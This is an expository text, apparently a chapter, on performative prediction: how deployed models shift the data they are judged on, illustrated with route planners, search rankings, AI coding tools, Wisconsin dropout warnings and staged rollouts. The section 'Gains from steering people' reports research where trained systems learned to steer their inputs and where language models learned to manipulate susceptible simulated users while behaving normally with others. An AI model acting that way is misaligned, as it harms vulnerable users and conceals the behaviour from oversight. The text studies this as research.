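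Importance weighting gives 21 minutes in both cases, because each driver's chance of taking each road is the same. If any two phones' draws have correlation ρ, the true average is about 25 + 5ρ minutes. An evaluator therefore needs to know how correlated the copies' choices are, as well as what each copy does on average.

Separate firms can also act alike. Suppose ten services each direct 10% of the drivers. If one of them sends all its customers down the side road while the others use the main road, its customers' journeys take 12 minutes, as predicted from the log. If all ten use the side road, every journey takes 30 minutes. The services could all do this without any agreement, for example if they bought their software from the same supplier.

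### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues combine the number of people a firm affects and the strength of their response in one measure. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in participants' data that it can cause by any one of its available actions:

P = maximum over actions f of [ average over participants u of the expected distance between z(u) and z_f(u) ]

Here z(u) is participant u's current data, and z_f(u) is what her data would be if the firm took action f. The investigator chooses the participants, the data, the distance and the set of actions. On a video platform, the participants could be creators, with the features of their videos as the data, or viewers, with the hours they spend on one genre as the data. The calculation doesn't use prices or require the investigator to define the market, which competition authorities find hard to do for digital platforms.

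Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little power loses little by training on its records and ignoring its own effects. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then:

loss of the learned model after deployment ≤ loss of the optimal model after deployment + 4 × L × P

The learned model is the one that performs best on the logged data. The optimal model is the performatively optimal one, meaning that it performs best on the data that results from deploying it.

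First, each deployment produces data within an average distance P of the current data, so the data from any two deployments are at most 2P apart.

Second, any model's loss on the logged data differs by at most 2LP from its loss on the data its own deployment produces.

The optimal model's loss on the log is at most 2LP higher than its loss after deployment. The learned model does at least as well on the log, and deploying it adds at most another 2LP to its loss. After deployment, the learned model's loss is therefore at most 4LP higher than the optimal model's.

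A firm with zero power therefore cannot do better than learning from its records. With positive power, the bound is often very loose. In the first video example, let θ range from 0 to 0.5. The platform can then change viewing by at most 10 percentage points, so P is 0.1. Since L is 1, the bound is 0.4, but ordinary learning leaves the platform's loss only 0.011 above the minimum.

High power also does not imply a large shift in the outcome a firm cares about, because the distance counts gains and losses alike. In the marketplace with 100 buyers, giving the new format to half the sellers raises or lowers a seller's expected sales by 0.33 on average, but total sales stay the same.

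### Monopolies, outside options and rivals

Hardt and colleagues apply the measure to strategic classification to find out what gives a firm power. The lender with a public cutoff illustrates their results. If a loan is worth $50 to an applicant and each extra point on her score costs her $1, she will raise her score by up to 50 points. If she could get a loan worth $30 to her from a credit union, the lender's loan would be worth only $20 more, and she would raise her score by at most 20 points. Better outside options therefore reduce the lender's power, while a monopolist can make people spend up to the full value of its service.

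Personalisation increases a lender's power to change its applicants' scores. A single cutoff of 600 affects only the 200 applicants just below it. If the lender could set each of its 1,200 applicants a cutoff 50 points above her unaided score, each would raise her score by the full 50 points.

Competition can reduce power to zero. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans, and each would lose money with a cutoff below 580. If both use 600, either can win all the applicants by lowering its cutoff slightly, so both end up at 580. If one then raises its cutoff, applicants go to the other and their scores stay the same, so neither lender has any power.

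The result requires identical services and applicants who know both rules and can switch freely. Few large platforms face such competition. Even when each firm has zero power, the firms together still have an effect, since people with scores just below 580 raise their scores to meet the common cutoff.

Hardt and colleagues model a market in which each participant picks one of many firms at random. If one of ten firms changes its model, only a tenth of the participants respond. As the number of firms grows, each firm's power approaches zero and the market approaches a performatively stable model. If the firms collude, their combined power equals that of a monopoly, and they would choose a performatively optimal model. Old data may therefore predict outcomes well when one small firm changes its policy alone, but poorly when the whole industry changes together.

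### How far a search engine can move clicks

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and put its own products in prominent boxes. One question in the case was how much traffic a search engine can redirect by rearranging its results.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this without access to Google's systems. They wrote a browser extension that could rearrange a results page before the user saw it, with a delay of about 40 milliseconds. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, hide advertisements and shopping boxes, or combine these changes. Over five months, 85 volunteers produced 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% of them on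 Google.

Google's top result received 43% of the clicks in its usual place. Its share fell to 24%, a relative drop of 44%, when the extension swapped it with the second result, and to about 16% when the extension swapped it with the third.

The researchers also examined the 3.2% of searches for which Google showed a shopping box. On those pages, the box reduced clicks on the top result by 23%. The box and advertisements together reduced clicks by 44% compared with a page that had neither, and moving the result down one place as well brought the loss to 66%.

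Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so the click log from any of these rankings would seem to confirm that ranking. In performative prediction terms, all of the rankings were close to stable. But Google's top choice got more clicks in first place than the results that replaced it there, so Google's order did partly reflect quality.

These figures are lower bounds on performative power, since Google could rearrange its pages in many other ways. They also assume no interference, meaning that a change to one search does not affect what the user does in the next. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept the changes small to make this assumption plausible. An earlier experiment on Bing, which formed part of the Commission's case, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the loss of quality. If Google permanently put worse results first, users might learn to look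 further down the page or change search engines, so the effect could differ from that of an occasional swap.

The researchers recruited the volunteers by contacting them personally, so the group may not represent all users. But the Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in Britain, so the result is less likely to be specific to this group.

To measure Google's power over a whole website, one also has to know how much of the site's traffic passes through Google. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner work through a hypothetical case. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's search visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. Google can redirect 66% of the clicks on a first result, and they multiply this by 0.8 to allow for a smaller effect in second place. The share of the site's search traffic that Google could influence is then:

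0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 0.30

If Google supplied only 10% of the site's search visitors, the result would be less than 4%. To have a large effect, a search engine needs both strong control over its own pages and a large share of the traffic. The 30% is better read as an illustration than as the conservative lower bound Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it, because three of the four inputs are assumptions and the 66% comes from a small and unusual group of searches.

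### The argument from capability

Call one policy more capable than another if it gets better results on the same cases. The argument that capability increases the deployment shift has four premises:

- A better policy finds actions that are rare or absent in the log.
- It attracts more users, so its reach grows.
- It gives other people stronger reasons to respond to it.
- It can improve its results by steering people.

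A log is less useful for judging a new policy when that policy takes new actions. Suppose a better route planner discovers a farm track that no driver in the log took. Overlap fails because the log has no travel times for the track, and it also has no data on how quickly the track fills up when drivers are sent there.

But many improvements come from choosing better among familiar actions. Suppose a clinic gives each of two drugs to 50 of its 100 patients at random and cures 60 of the 100. A better policy also gives each drug to 50 patients, but it gives each patient the drug that suits them and cures 80. Demand for each drug stays the same, so the improvement does not affect prices or supplies, and an evaluator could predict it accurately from a log with enough information about the patients.

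Other people's reasons to respond depend on what they can gain. Suppose it costs a consultant $1,000 to work out a lender's scoring rule, and applicants will pay $5 each for the advice. The consultant profits only if more than 200 of them buy it. A lender with 100 applicants can use the same rule for years without trouble, while a lender with a million will soon face applicants who know it well. Reach can therefore strengthen the response in each case.

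A better policy attracts more attempts to exploit it, but it may also leave less to exploit. If a lender could observe whether people are able to repay, they would have no reason to raise their scores without becoming more able to repay. In the Kenyan field experiment, revealing the details of a rule reduced the performance of the strategy-robust rules much less than that of the ordinary ones.

### AI coding tools and the growth of reach

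Software development shows how quickly useful AI can spread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Google report that put adoption at 90% and a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they used AI every day. At the software company studied in the paper, the share of proposed code changes that the company attributed to AI rose from near zero to about 90% in about a year.

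The share of people who use a tool can be much higher than the share of work it does. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code in 30 million contributions to GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States and that this had raised quarterly output by 3.6%. These estimates date from June 2025, before most of the increase at the company that He and colleagues studied.

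These figures combine code written by many AI models. The more similarly those models behave, the more their combined reach matters, rather than the reach of any one model. If they all recommended the same software library, for example, its maintainers would see the same influx of users as if one model had written all the code.

The spread of coding tools supports the premise that capable systems gain users, but capability may not have been the only cause. The company's chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI, and the company paid for the tools without limiting their use.

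### More code than finished software

When nearly every developer writes code faster, code review may limit how much they finish. Suppose ten developers each propose five changes a week, and their colleagues can review 60 changes a week. If one developer starts using AI and proposes ten, the total is 55, and the colleagues can review them all. In a trial with only that developer, their output would double. If all ten developers do the same, they propose 100 changes but their colleagues can review only 60, so the team's output rises by 20%.

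He and colleagues followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the main program. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review.

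The company responded by changing how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment, as one would expect if people had no extra time for careful reading.

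The company merged the extra pull requests at nearly the same rate as before and did not have to revert a larger share of them. He and colleagues warn that these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. But a merged change no longer implied a careful human review. People had read most of the changes in a 2024 log, so that log would be a poor guide to the quality of merged code in 2026.

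Their study also shows a favourable response to deployment. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with use, reaching roughly twice the old level after nine months. A short trial would have missed most of that gain. The researchers cannot separate the benefit of practice from improvements in the AI models over the same months, and developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers regard the results as an upper bound for the industry because the company offered unusually good conditions.

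Merged changes are not yet finished products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to release. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all three kinds of tool they studied, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects by 50%, and the number of releases (versions ready for use) by only 30%.

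The first and last of those figures are not fully comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for autonomous agents, because those agents cannot release software directly. Without them, the increase in commits is 140%, still far above 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work that AI has not sped up. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution between the two of 0.25. This means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, the formula for a single stage is:

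output = [ 0.5 × code^(−3) + 0.5 × effort^(−3) ]^(−1/3)

Suppose both inputs start at 1. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

The pattern fits a bottleneck but does not prove that one exists. A team that publishes a new version every month will have 12 releases a year however much code it writes, and each version may contain more. AI tools may also write longer code for the same feature, or encourage developers to start projects they never meant to release. Fitting the model gives an elasticity under any of these explanations, because the model assumes human effort at the later stages causes the gap.

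The gap between commits and releases is also different from a deployment shift. It appears when one compares two outcomes for the same developers, so it could exist even if only one developer used AI. An analyst who used logged commits to estimate the gain in releases would overestimate it, but because they chose the wrong outcome, not because of a shift. Measuring a shift would require comparing AI's effect on releases when few developers use it with its effect when most do.

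Better evidence of interference comes from four large app stores. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps since mid-2025, with large increases in some stores and little change in one, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. This would happen if new apps mostly took users from one another, like the sellers who compete for 100 buyers. It would also happen if the additional apps were poor, or if users needed more time to find them. The researchers say they cannot distinguish between the last two explanations with their data.

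### Gains from steering people

In the first video example, the platform could achieve a lower loss than the stable model by exaggerating its predictions. Any firm with performative power may have such an opportunity, but must learn how its deployments affect outcomes to find it.

Live tests provide that information. If the platform gave each model to a random group of users and kept the one with the lower loss, it would choose the model with exaggerated predictions, even if nobody intended to influence viewers. The test could be small, because each viewer in this example responds only to what the platform shows her. A policy can therefore steer viewers without wide reach, although its reach determines how many people it steers.

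Early research showed that training could produce this behaviour in simulations. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues found that a system rewarded only for immediate results could still learn to change its future inputs if an outer training process selected among systems by their later performance. In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the few users who were susceptible and behaved normally with the rest. Both results show that the incentive can affect what a system learns, but they involve artificial users and older systems.

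The search experiment involved real people, but it tested a different part of the premise. It shows that a search engine can steer clicks, but not whether a ranking algorithm learns to do so for its own benefit. It also suggests that steering may require little capability, since swapping two links was enough to take away almost half of the top result's clicks. A more capable system might find subtler methods or tailor them to each person, and personalisation does increase power in the model of Hardt and colleagues. None of these studies shows how much capability adds to a system's power over real users.

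### Limits on the shift

The largest shift in the route example comes from a crude policy that sends everyone down the same road. A route planner with no customers would have no effect on traffic, however good its routes were. Capability matters in this example mainly because it attracts more drivers, so a dominant firm with a mediocre policy can cause a larger shift than a small firm with an excellent one.

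Each further change in a policy can also produce a smaller response than the last. Under the square-root law, a tenfold increase in the size of an order raises its impact on the price only about threefold. In the search experiment, moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks by 19 percentage points, and moving it down a second place reduced it by only 8 more. The shift still grows in such cases, but a linear forecast from the first step would overestimate it.

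A capable policy might also predict its own effects. If the navigation service accounted for how the side road fills up, then at full reach it would send half its customers there, and the average journey would take 25 minutes instead of 30. At 60% reach it would send five sixths of them, for an average of 21.7 minutes instead of 22. Importance weighting would estimate 21 and 15 minutes for these two plans. The shifts are 4 and 6.7 minutes, compared with 18 and 10 when the service sends all its customers to the side road.

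Foresight reduces the shift here because congestion harms the service's own customers. When a firm gains from the response, foresight can increase the shift. The video platform that anticipates its effects chooses the exaggerated predictions and moves viewing further from its original level than the one that only retrains.

Even a policy that accounts perfectly for its own effects can look bad when judged by an old log. The even split, for example, looks worse than sending everyone down the side road. To justify the split, the service would need evidence from outside the log of how journey times rise with traffic.

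## Estimating the response from past and partial deployments

Records from a second policy can supply some of that evidence. Suppose the navigation service also has records from a morning when it sent 300 of its 1,000 drivers down the side road. Those trips took 16 minutes, compared with 12 minutes when it sent 100. By comparing the two logs, the service can see that the road slows as it fills, which it couldn't have learned from either log alone.

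The service can see this only if it keeps the two logs separate. If an analyst pools the records and weights them as though one policy had produced them, the 400 side-road trips average 15 minutes. The analyst would then estimate 15 minutes for sending everyone there, when the true figure is still 30. Comparing the two logs also assumes that nothing else changed between the two mornings. If there were roadworks on the second morning, the service would wrongly attribute the delay they caused to its own drivers.

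### A limit on the risk of an untried model

*Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses data from an earlier model φ to bound how badly a new model θ can perform.

The new model's performative risk is its risk on the earlier model's data, which the company can calculate from its records, plus the deployment shift. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the shift is at most L times the distance between D(θ) and D(φ). That distance is in turn at most the sensitivity ε times the distance between the models. This gives:

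Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(φ)) + L × ε × distance between θ and φ

The same steps give a lower limit, with a minus sign in front of the last term. With L = 1, ε = 0.2 and a distance of 0.5, the allowance is 0.1 in each direction.

These numbers are for the first video example, in which the original log corresponds to φ = 0. The most extreme model, θ = 0.5, predicts that visitors will watch every music video and no lectures. Its loss on the original log is 0.3, so its loss after deployment must be between 0.2 and 0.4. Data from another deployment give another range, and the true loss must lie in both ranges. The table adds data from deploying the stable model, θ = 0.25.

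| New model | Range from the original log | Range from the stable model's data | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.333 | 0.161 to 0.294 | 0.178 to 0.211 | 0.183 |
| θ = 0.5 | 0.200 to 0.400 | 0.200 to 0.300 | 0.200 |

The stable model has a loss of 0.188. Even the best-case loss for θ = 0.5 is higher, so the platform can reject that model without deploying it. The other model might be an improvement and is worth trying, and it is in fact the optimal model.

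The ranges are narrow because the platform can recalculate any model's loss on data it already has. If it knew only the losses of the models it had deployed, it would also have to allow for the direct effect of changing θ on the loss. In this example, that would raise the allowance from 0.2 to 2.2 per unit of distance, and the stable model's result would be consistent with any loss from 0 to 0.74 for θ = 0.5.

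To estimate the loss of every possible model to within 0.01, the platform needs a deployed model within 0.05 of each one. Five deployments are enough when θ is a single number between 0 and 0.5. With ten such parameters, the platform would need at least about ten million. Jagadeesan and colleagues reduce the number of deployments by deploying models one at a time and skipping those that earlier results have ruled out, but the worst case still grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

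A company that uses the algorithm has to supply L and ε. It can work out L from its loss function, but the sensitivity ε is much harder to find because it is a limit on the response to every possible change of model, including changes the company has never made. Two past deployments show how far the data moved between those two models, which gives a lower bound on ε but not an upper bound. If people's response to a cutoff is a sudden jump, no finite ε is large enough.

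Sensitivity can also change. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest thinking of a traffic app's ε as proportional to its number of users, so if the user base doubled, last year's correct value would now be half what it should be. Underestimating ε creates false confidence. If the video platform had assumed 0.05 instead of 0.2, it would have calculated a lower limit of 0.190 for the optimal model and rejected that model in favour of the stable one.

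### Predicting from predictions

Another approach is to learn from past records how predictions change outcomes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies a simple version. The company records each person's features, the prediction it made for them, and the eventual outcome. It then trains a second model to predict the outcome from the features and the prediction. To evaluate a new predictive model, the company feeds that model's predictions into the second model, which estimates the resulting outcomes.

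This might fail for a bank that charges more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default. Suppose each missed payment on an applicant's record adds 2 percentage points to her chance of default, and each point of predicted risk adds another half point because of the extra interest. The bank's old model predicted 4 points of risk per missed payment, so it predicted that 12% of applicants with three missed payments would default. 12% of them did, with 6 points due to their circumstances and 6 to the extra interest.

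The bank now considers a model that would predict only 2 points per missed payment. Three explanations fit its old records perfectly, but they disagree about what would happen to these applicants, whose new prediction would be 6%:

| Explanation of the old records | Forecast under the new model |
|---|---|
| 4 points per missed payment, no effect of predictions | 12% |
| The default rate equals the prediction | 6% |
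| 2 points per missed payment, plus half the prediction | 9% |

The last explanation is correct, but the bank cannot tell this from its records, however many it has. The old model always gave the same prediction to people with the same features, so the records cannot separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any deterministic past model unless the analyst can make further assumptions about what determines outcomes. In one of their simulations, the second model learned the equivalent of the middle row and forecast worse than a model that ignored the predictions altogether.

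Randomising the predictions solves the problem. Suppose the bank had given a random half of the applicants with three missed payments a prediction of 10% and the others 14%, and set their interest accordingly. Then 11% and 13% would have defaulted, so the bank could see that each extra point of prediction adds half a point to the default rate. Without further assumptions, the records identify outcomes only for predictions that the old policy had some chance of making, which is the overlap condition again. To forecast the result of a 6% prediction, the bank must assume that the effect stays the same below 10%. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation stops lenders from assigning interest rates at random, but noise that a company adds to its predictions to protect privacy would serve the same purpose.

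Data from a deterministic model can be enough to estimate how predictions affect outcomes if the model was more complicated than the process it predicted. If the bank's old model had predicted default risks of 2%, 6% and 12% for applicants with one, two and three missed payments, then 3%, 7% and 12% of them would have defaulted. An analyst who knows that each missed payment directly adds the same amount to the risk can attribute the curve in the default rates to the predictions, and so recover their effect. But if the direct effect also curves, this method gives the wrong answer, and the analyst could not detect the error from the records.

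When predictions come in a few categories, people just above and just below a cutoff are nearly alike but get different labels. Comparing their outcomes gives the effect of the label for people near the cutoff. Extending the result to everyone else requires assuming that the label's effect doesn't depend on a person's features.

In simulations based on American census records, the second model forecast well under each of these three conditions. With 5,000 records, its errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend using the method to guide small updates. They also assume that a prediction affects only the person it concerns, and that people do not change their features in response to the model. The method would therefore miss the congestion on the side road and the applicants who raise their scores to reach a lender's cutoff.

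### School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Even good records may reveal little, as a large case from Wisconsin shows. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk, and the department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first. These warnings were meant to make the predictions wrong by prompting help that would make pupils more likely to graduate.

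*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 pupils who received risk scores in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of the low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group, so the scores clearly distinguished which pupils were at risk. These rates don't show whether the labels helped, because the pupils labeled high-risk would have been the most likely to drop out even without the labels.

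To find out, the researchers compared pupils on either side of the cutoffs. The system labeled pupils high-risk if they scored below about 0.755 and moderate-risk if they scored just above that. Pupils within 0.01 of this cutoff should differ little except in their label.

| Change of label | Pupils near the cutoff | Change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
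| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both estimates suggest a benefit, and a gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, but either could be due to chance. Farina and Perdomo cite a jump in Wisconsin's graduation rates as a practical example of a discontinuous response, but these figures are also consistent with no jump. The estimates are this uncertain because fewer than 1% of the 215,000 pupils in the records were close enough to the upper cutoff to count.

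It is also unclear what the estimates measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores, so a small effect could mean that the help did not work or that few pupils received any. Interference could also affect the estimates. If a counsellor has time for only 20 pupils, a high-risk label may move one pupil onto her list and another off it. The comparison at the cutoff would then show a gain even if total graduations stayed the same.

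Among white pupils to whom the system gave a 35% chance of graduating on time, about 80% did so. The warnings are unlikely to have caused the whole 45-point gap, since their effect at the cutoff was about 5 points. The department trained each year's model on pupils from several years earlier, so a general rise in graduation rates could produce the same gap, as could an error in the model.

Perdomo and colleagues also evaluate a policy, never tried in Wisconsin, of choosing pupils using only information about their schools and districts. They argue that it would raise graduation rates at least as much as the individual scores did, assuming that help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. The argument is persuasive about whom to help, but it leaves out the response to the change. Five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, so the new policy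 might give their counsellors far more work than the old one, and one could not tell from the records how well they would cope.

### Modelling the response or searching without a model

A company has data only from models it has already deployed, as Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, so some extrapolation is unavoidable. The company can reduce the amount of data it needs by using a parametric model, which assumes a formula for the response with a few unknown numbers, and estimating those numbers from its past deployments. A simple example is a straight line for journey times, with a starting time and a slope to estimate.

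The formula can be useful even if it is wrong. Suppose the side road actually takes 10 + 20x² minutes, and the navigation service fits a straight line to trials at 20% and 60% of drivers. The trips take 10.8 and 17.2 minutes, so the line is 7.6 + 16x. Using this line, the service calculates that it should send 70% of drivers to the side road. The average journey is then 22.9 minutes, compared with 22.3 for the best possible split and 30 if everyone takes the side road. More trips at 20% and 60% would not close the half-minute gap from the best split, because the error comes from fitting a straight line to a curve.

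A model-free search assumes no formula for the response. The service would try many different splits, or use ranges like those of Jagadeesan and colleagues to choose which to try. With enough trials, it would find the best split, whatever the shape of the response.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a 2024 analysis of this choice by Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic. The parametric approach has an error from using the wrong formula, which more data does not remove, and a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The model-free search avoids the formula error, but its statistical error shrinks only as about n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. Reducing the statistical error to a tenth of its size takes 100 times as many records with the parametric approach and, if there are five parameters, a million times as many with the search. A company with little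 data may therefore do better with a formula it knows is only roughly right.

Cyffers and colleagues propose an intermediate method, in which the analyst specifies how a model changes the data but does not need a formula for the data themselves. For example, a lender might assume that weaker applicants raise each feature in proportion to its weight in the scoring rule, and take everything else about applicants from its records. The lender still has to be right about how applicants respond. In one example with ten parameters, an older method that also requires a formula for the data gives an estimate with at least six times the variance, so it would need at least six times as many records to match the new method's precision.

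### Gradual rollouts

A company can introduce a new policy in stages and measure the response at each one, instead of relying on old deployments. Suppose the navigation service sends 10% of drivers down the side road, then 20%. If the road takes 10 + 20x minutes, where x is the share of drivers sent down it, the trips take 12 and 14 minutes. A straight line through these two points gives 30 minutes at 100%, which is correct.

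Now suppose the road takes 10 + 20x⁴ minutes. It also takes 30 minutes when everyone uses it, but the two pilots give 10.00 and 10.03 minutes, so the straight line through them predicts 10.3 minutes at full reach. This shape is realistic. Traffic planners still use a 1964 formula from the US Bureau of Public Roads in which delays grow with the fourth power of traffic.

The service would probably not notice the difference between the pilots. If journey times have a standard deviation of 3 minutes and there are 1,000 drivers a day, detecting a change of 0.03 minutes would take roughly 600 mornings at each level. Trips would take 11.3 minutes at 50% rollout and 18.2 minutes at 80%, so more than half of the total delay would appear in the last fifth of the rollout.

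A rollout can lead to a good decision even when it gives a poor forecast. As the service increases the share, the average journey for all drivers falls to 20.6 minutes at 50% and 19.3 at 67%, then rises to 20.6 at 80%. A service that kept measuring would see the average rise and could return to the previous share. This works only if the service can reverse the effects of the last step and the harm appears before the next one. A clinic that gradually prescribes more of an antibiotic cannot remove the resistant infections by returning to its previous level of prescribing.

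### Testing for interference as the allocation grows

Technology companies usually introduce new features by giving them to a growing share of users at random. In 2023, Kevin Han, Shuangning Li and colleagues proposed using these stages to test for interference, and described how LinkedIn screens its marketplace experiments with such tests. One of their tests compares two stages and allows for changes over time that affect all users equally. Without interference, the average outcome should then change by the same amount for people who have the feature in both stages as for people who have it in neither.

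In the marketplace with 100 buyers, suppose the share of sellers with the new format rises from 10% to 50%. Expected sales fall by 0.48 (from 1.82 to 1.33) for sellers who have the format throughout and by 0.24 (from 0.91 to 0.67) for sellers who never have it. Because these changes differ, the test would detect interference with enough sellers. A single-stage experiment would show a 100% gain at either share, so it wouldn't reveal the interference.

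This test would miss the effect of expanding the nursery vouchers. When the share of families with vouchers rises from 10% to 50%, nursery use falls from 71.2% to 68% among families who have them throughout and from 59.2% to 56% among families who never do. Both groups fall by 3.2 points because they face the same rising fee. To the analyst, this looks like an outside change that affected everyone, such as the start of the summer holidays. Only a comparison with another city, where the vouchers did not expand, would show that the expansion caused the fall.

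The test can also indicate interference when there is none. If shoppers buy twice as much in December as in November, a format that doubles sales will add twice as many sales per seller in December, even though no seller affects another. A company should therefore follow up a positive result with a cluster or switchback experiment, and take only weak reassurance from a negative one.

### Extrapolating from a staggered rollout

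Other methods use the stages to estimate the effect of a full launch. In 2022, Mayleen Cortez, Matthew Eichhorn and Christina Lee Yu showed how to do this without knowing who affects whom. They assume that a person's outcome depends on others' treatments only through combinations of at most β people. The average outcome is then a polynomial of degree β in the share treated, so measurements at β + 1 different shares are enough to calculate its value at 100%.

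In the route example, the average journey over all drivers is 30 − 20x + 20x² minutes, so β is 2 and three stages are enough. At 0%, 10% and 20%, the averages are 30, 28.2 and 26.8 minutes. The polynomial through these points gives:

average at 100% = 36 × 30 − 80 × 28.2 + 45 × 26.8 = 30

The answer is exactly right, but the large multipliers also apply to any errors. An error of 0.1 minutes in the middle measurement would change the forecast by 8 minutes. With stages at 0%, 25% and 50%, the multipliers are 3, −8 and 6, so the same error would change the forecast by only 0.8 minutes. Large stages are therefore the most useful for forecasting a launch, but they are also the ones a cautious company is least willing to run.

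With the fourth-power road, the average journey time is a polynomial of degree 5. A company that assumed degree 2 and stopped at 20% would forecast 10.3 minutes. If it knew the right degree and used six evenly spaced stages up to 20%, a measurement error of 0.1 minutes at one stage could change the forecast by more than 48,000 minutes.

The estimator also requires that the company choose people at random at each stage, that responses appear before the next measurement, and that nothing else change during the rollout. Ariel Boyarsky, Hongseok Namkoong and Jean Pouget-Abadie suggested in 2023 that a company compare several models of interference by leaving out one stage at a time and checking which model best predicts the omitted stage. The company can use this to rule out a model that is wrong within the range of the rollout, but not to tell a flat line from a fourth power when all the stages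 are below 20%.

### Social programmes that changed at scale

When governments and charities have expanded programmes that did well in trials, the results have sometimes shown what a small trial can miss. In the 1980s, an experiment in Tennessee found that young pupils learned more in smaller classes. In 1996, California began paying schools statewide to cut early classes from about 30 pupils to 20. Schools had to hire thousands of extra teachers at once, whereas a trial in a few schools would not have run short of good teachers. Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin later found that smaller classes raised results, but that an influx of inexperienced teachers cancelled some of the gain, and in some schools all of it.

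The effect of scale can also be favourable. In Bangladesh, Agha Ali Akram and colleagues offered poor villagers bus fare to look for work in the city during the hungry season, and varied the share of villagers who received an offer across 133 villages. People were more likely to accept when more of their neighbours had offers, and farm wages rose in the villages they left. In India, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues studied a reform that made a public employment scheme pay workers more reliably. The state introduced the reform across large districts in a random order. Poor households' earnings rose by 14%, and 86% of the gain came from work outside the scheme, because private employers had to pay more. A trial with a few households in each district would have missed most of the benefit.

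In other cases the programme itself changed. When a charity in Kenya placed extra teachers on short contracts in schools, test scores rose. Tessa Bold and colleagues found no gain when the government ran the same policy. The government paid the teachers late and monitored them less, and the national plan provoked a fight with the teachers' union. In Bangladesh, a much larger version of the bus-fare programme failed to increase migration, apparently in part because staff gave loans to people who would have travelled anyway.

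These failures are only partly deployment shifts, in which the world responds to an unchanged policy. A badly run programme is a different version of the treatment, which violates SUTVA's other assumption, that the treatment has only one version. The distinction matters for forecasting, because better management might have made the Kenyan programme work but would not have supplied California with experienced teachers. Researchers also had reasons to study these particular cases, so the cases don't show how often programmes change at scale. They do show that the direction of the change is hard to guess, and that trials in whole districts or villages can measure it.

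### A staged release of an AI model

AI companies also release models in stages. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations access to its GPT-6 Astra model. It said paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get access over the following days. The general version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks and defence, but OpenAI planned to give a small group of testers the full capabilities.

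The limited phase could show how the model performed on real work, how often its safeguards blocked legitimate requests and whether early users found ways round them. If everyone in an organisation used the model, the phase could also show some of the responses to full adoption there. For example, if all the developers at a software company adopted it, the code reviewers might soon be unable to keep up, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

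The limited phase would not reveal responses that depend on use across many organisations. Suppose 50 organisations each use the model to find and report four faults a week in a free software library. Its volunteer maintainers can check 300 reports a week, so they can handle all 200. With 5,000 organisations, they would receive 20,000 reports a week, many of them duplicates, because copies of one model tend to notice the same faults. The limited phase would have shown only that the reports were useful. It would also reveal little about wages, prices for freelance work or the behaviour of criminals, who have more reason to study a model's weaknesses once millions of people rely on it.

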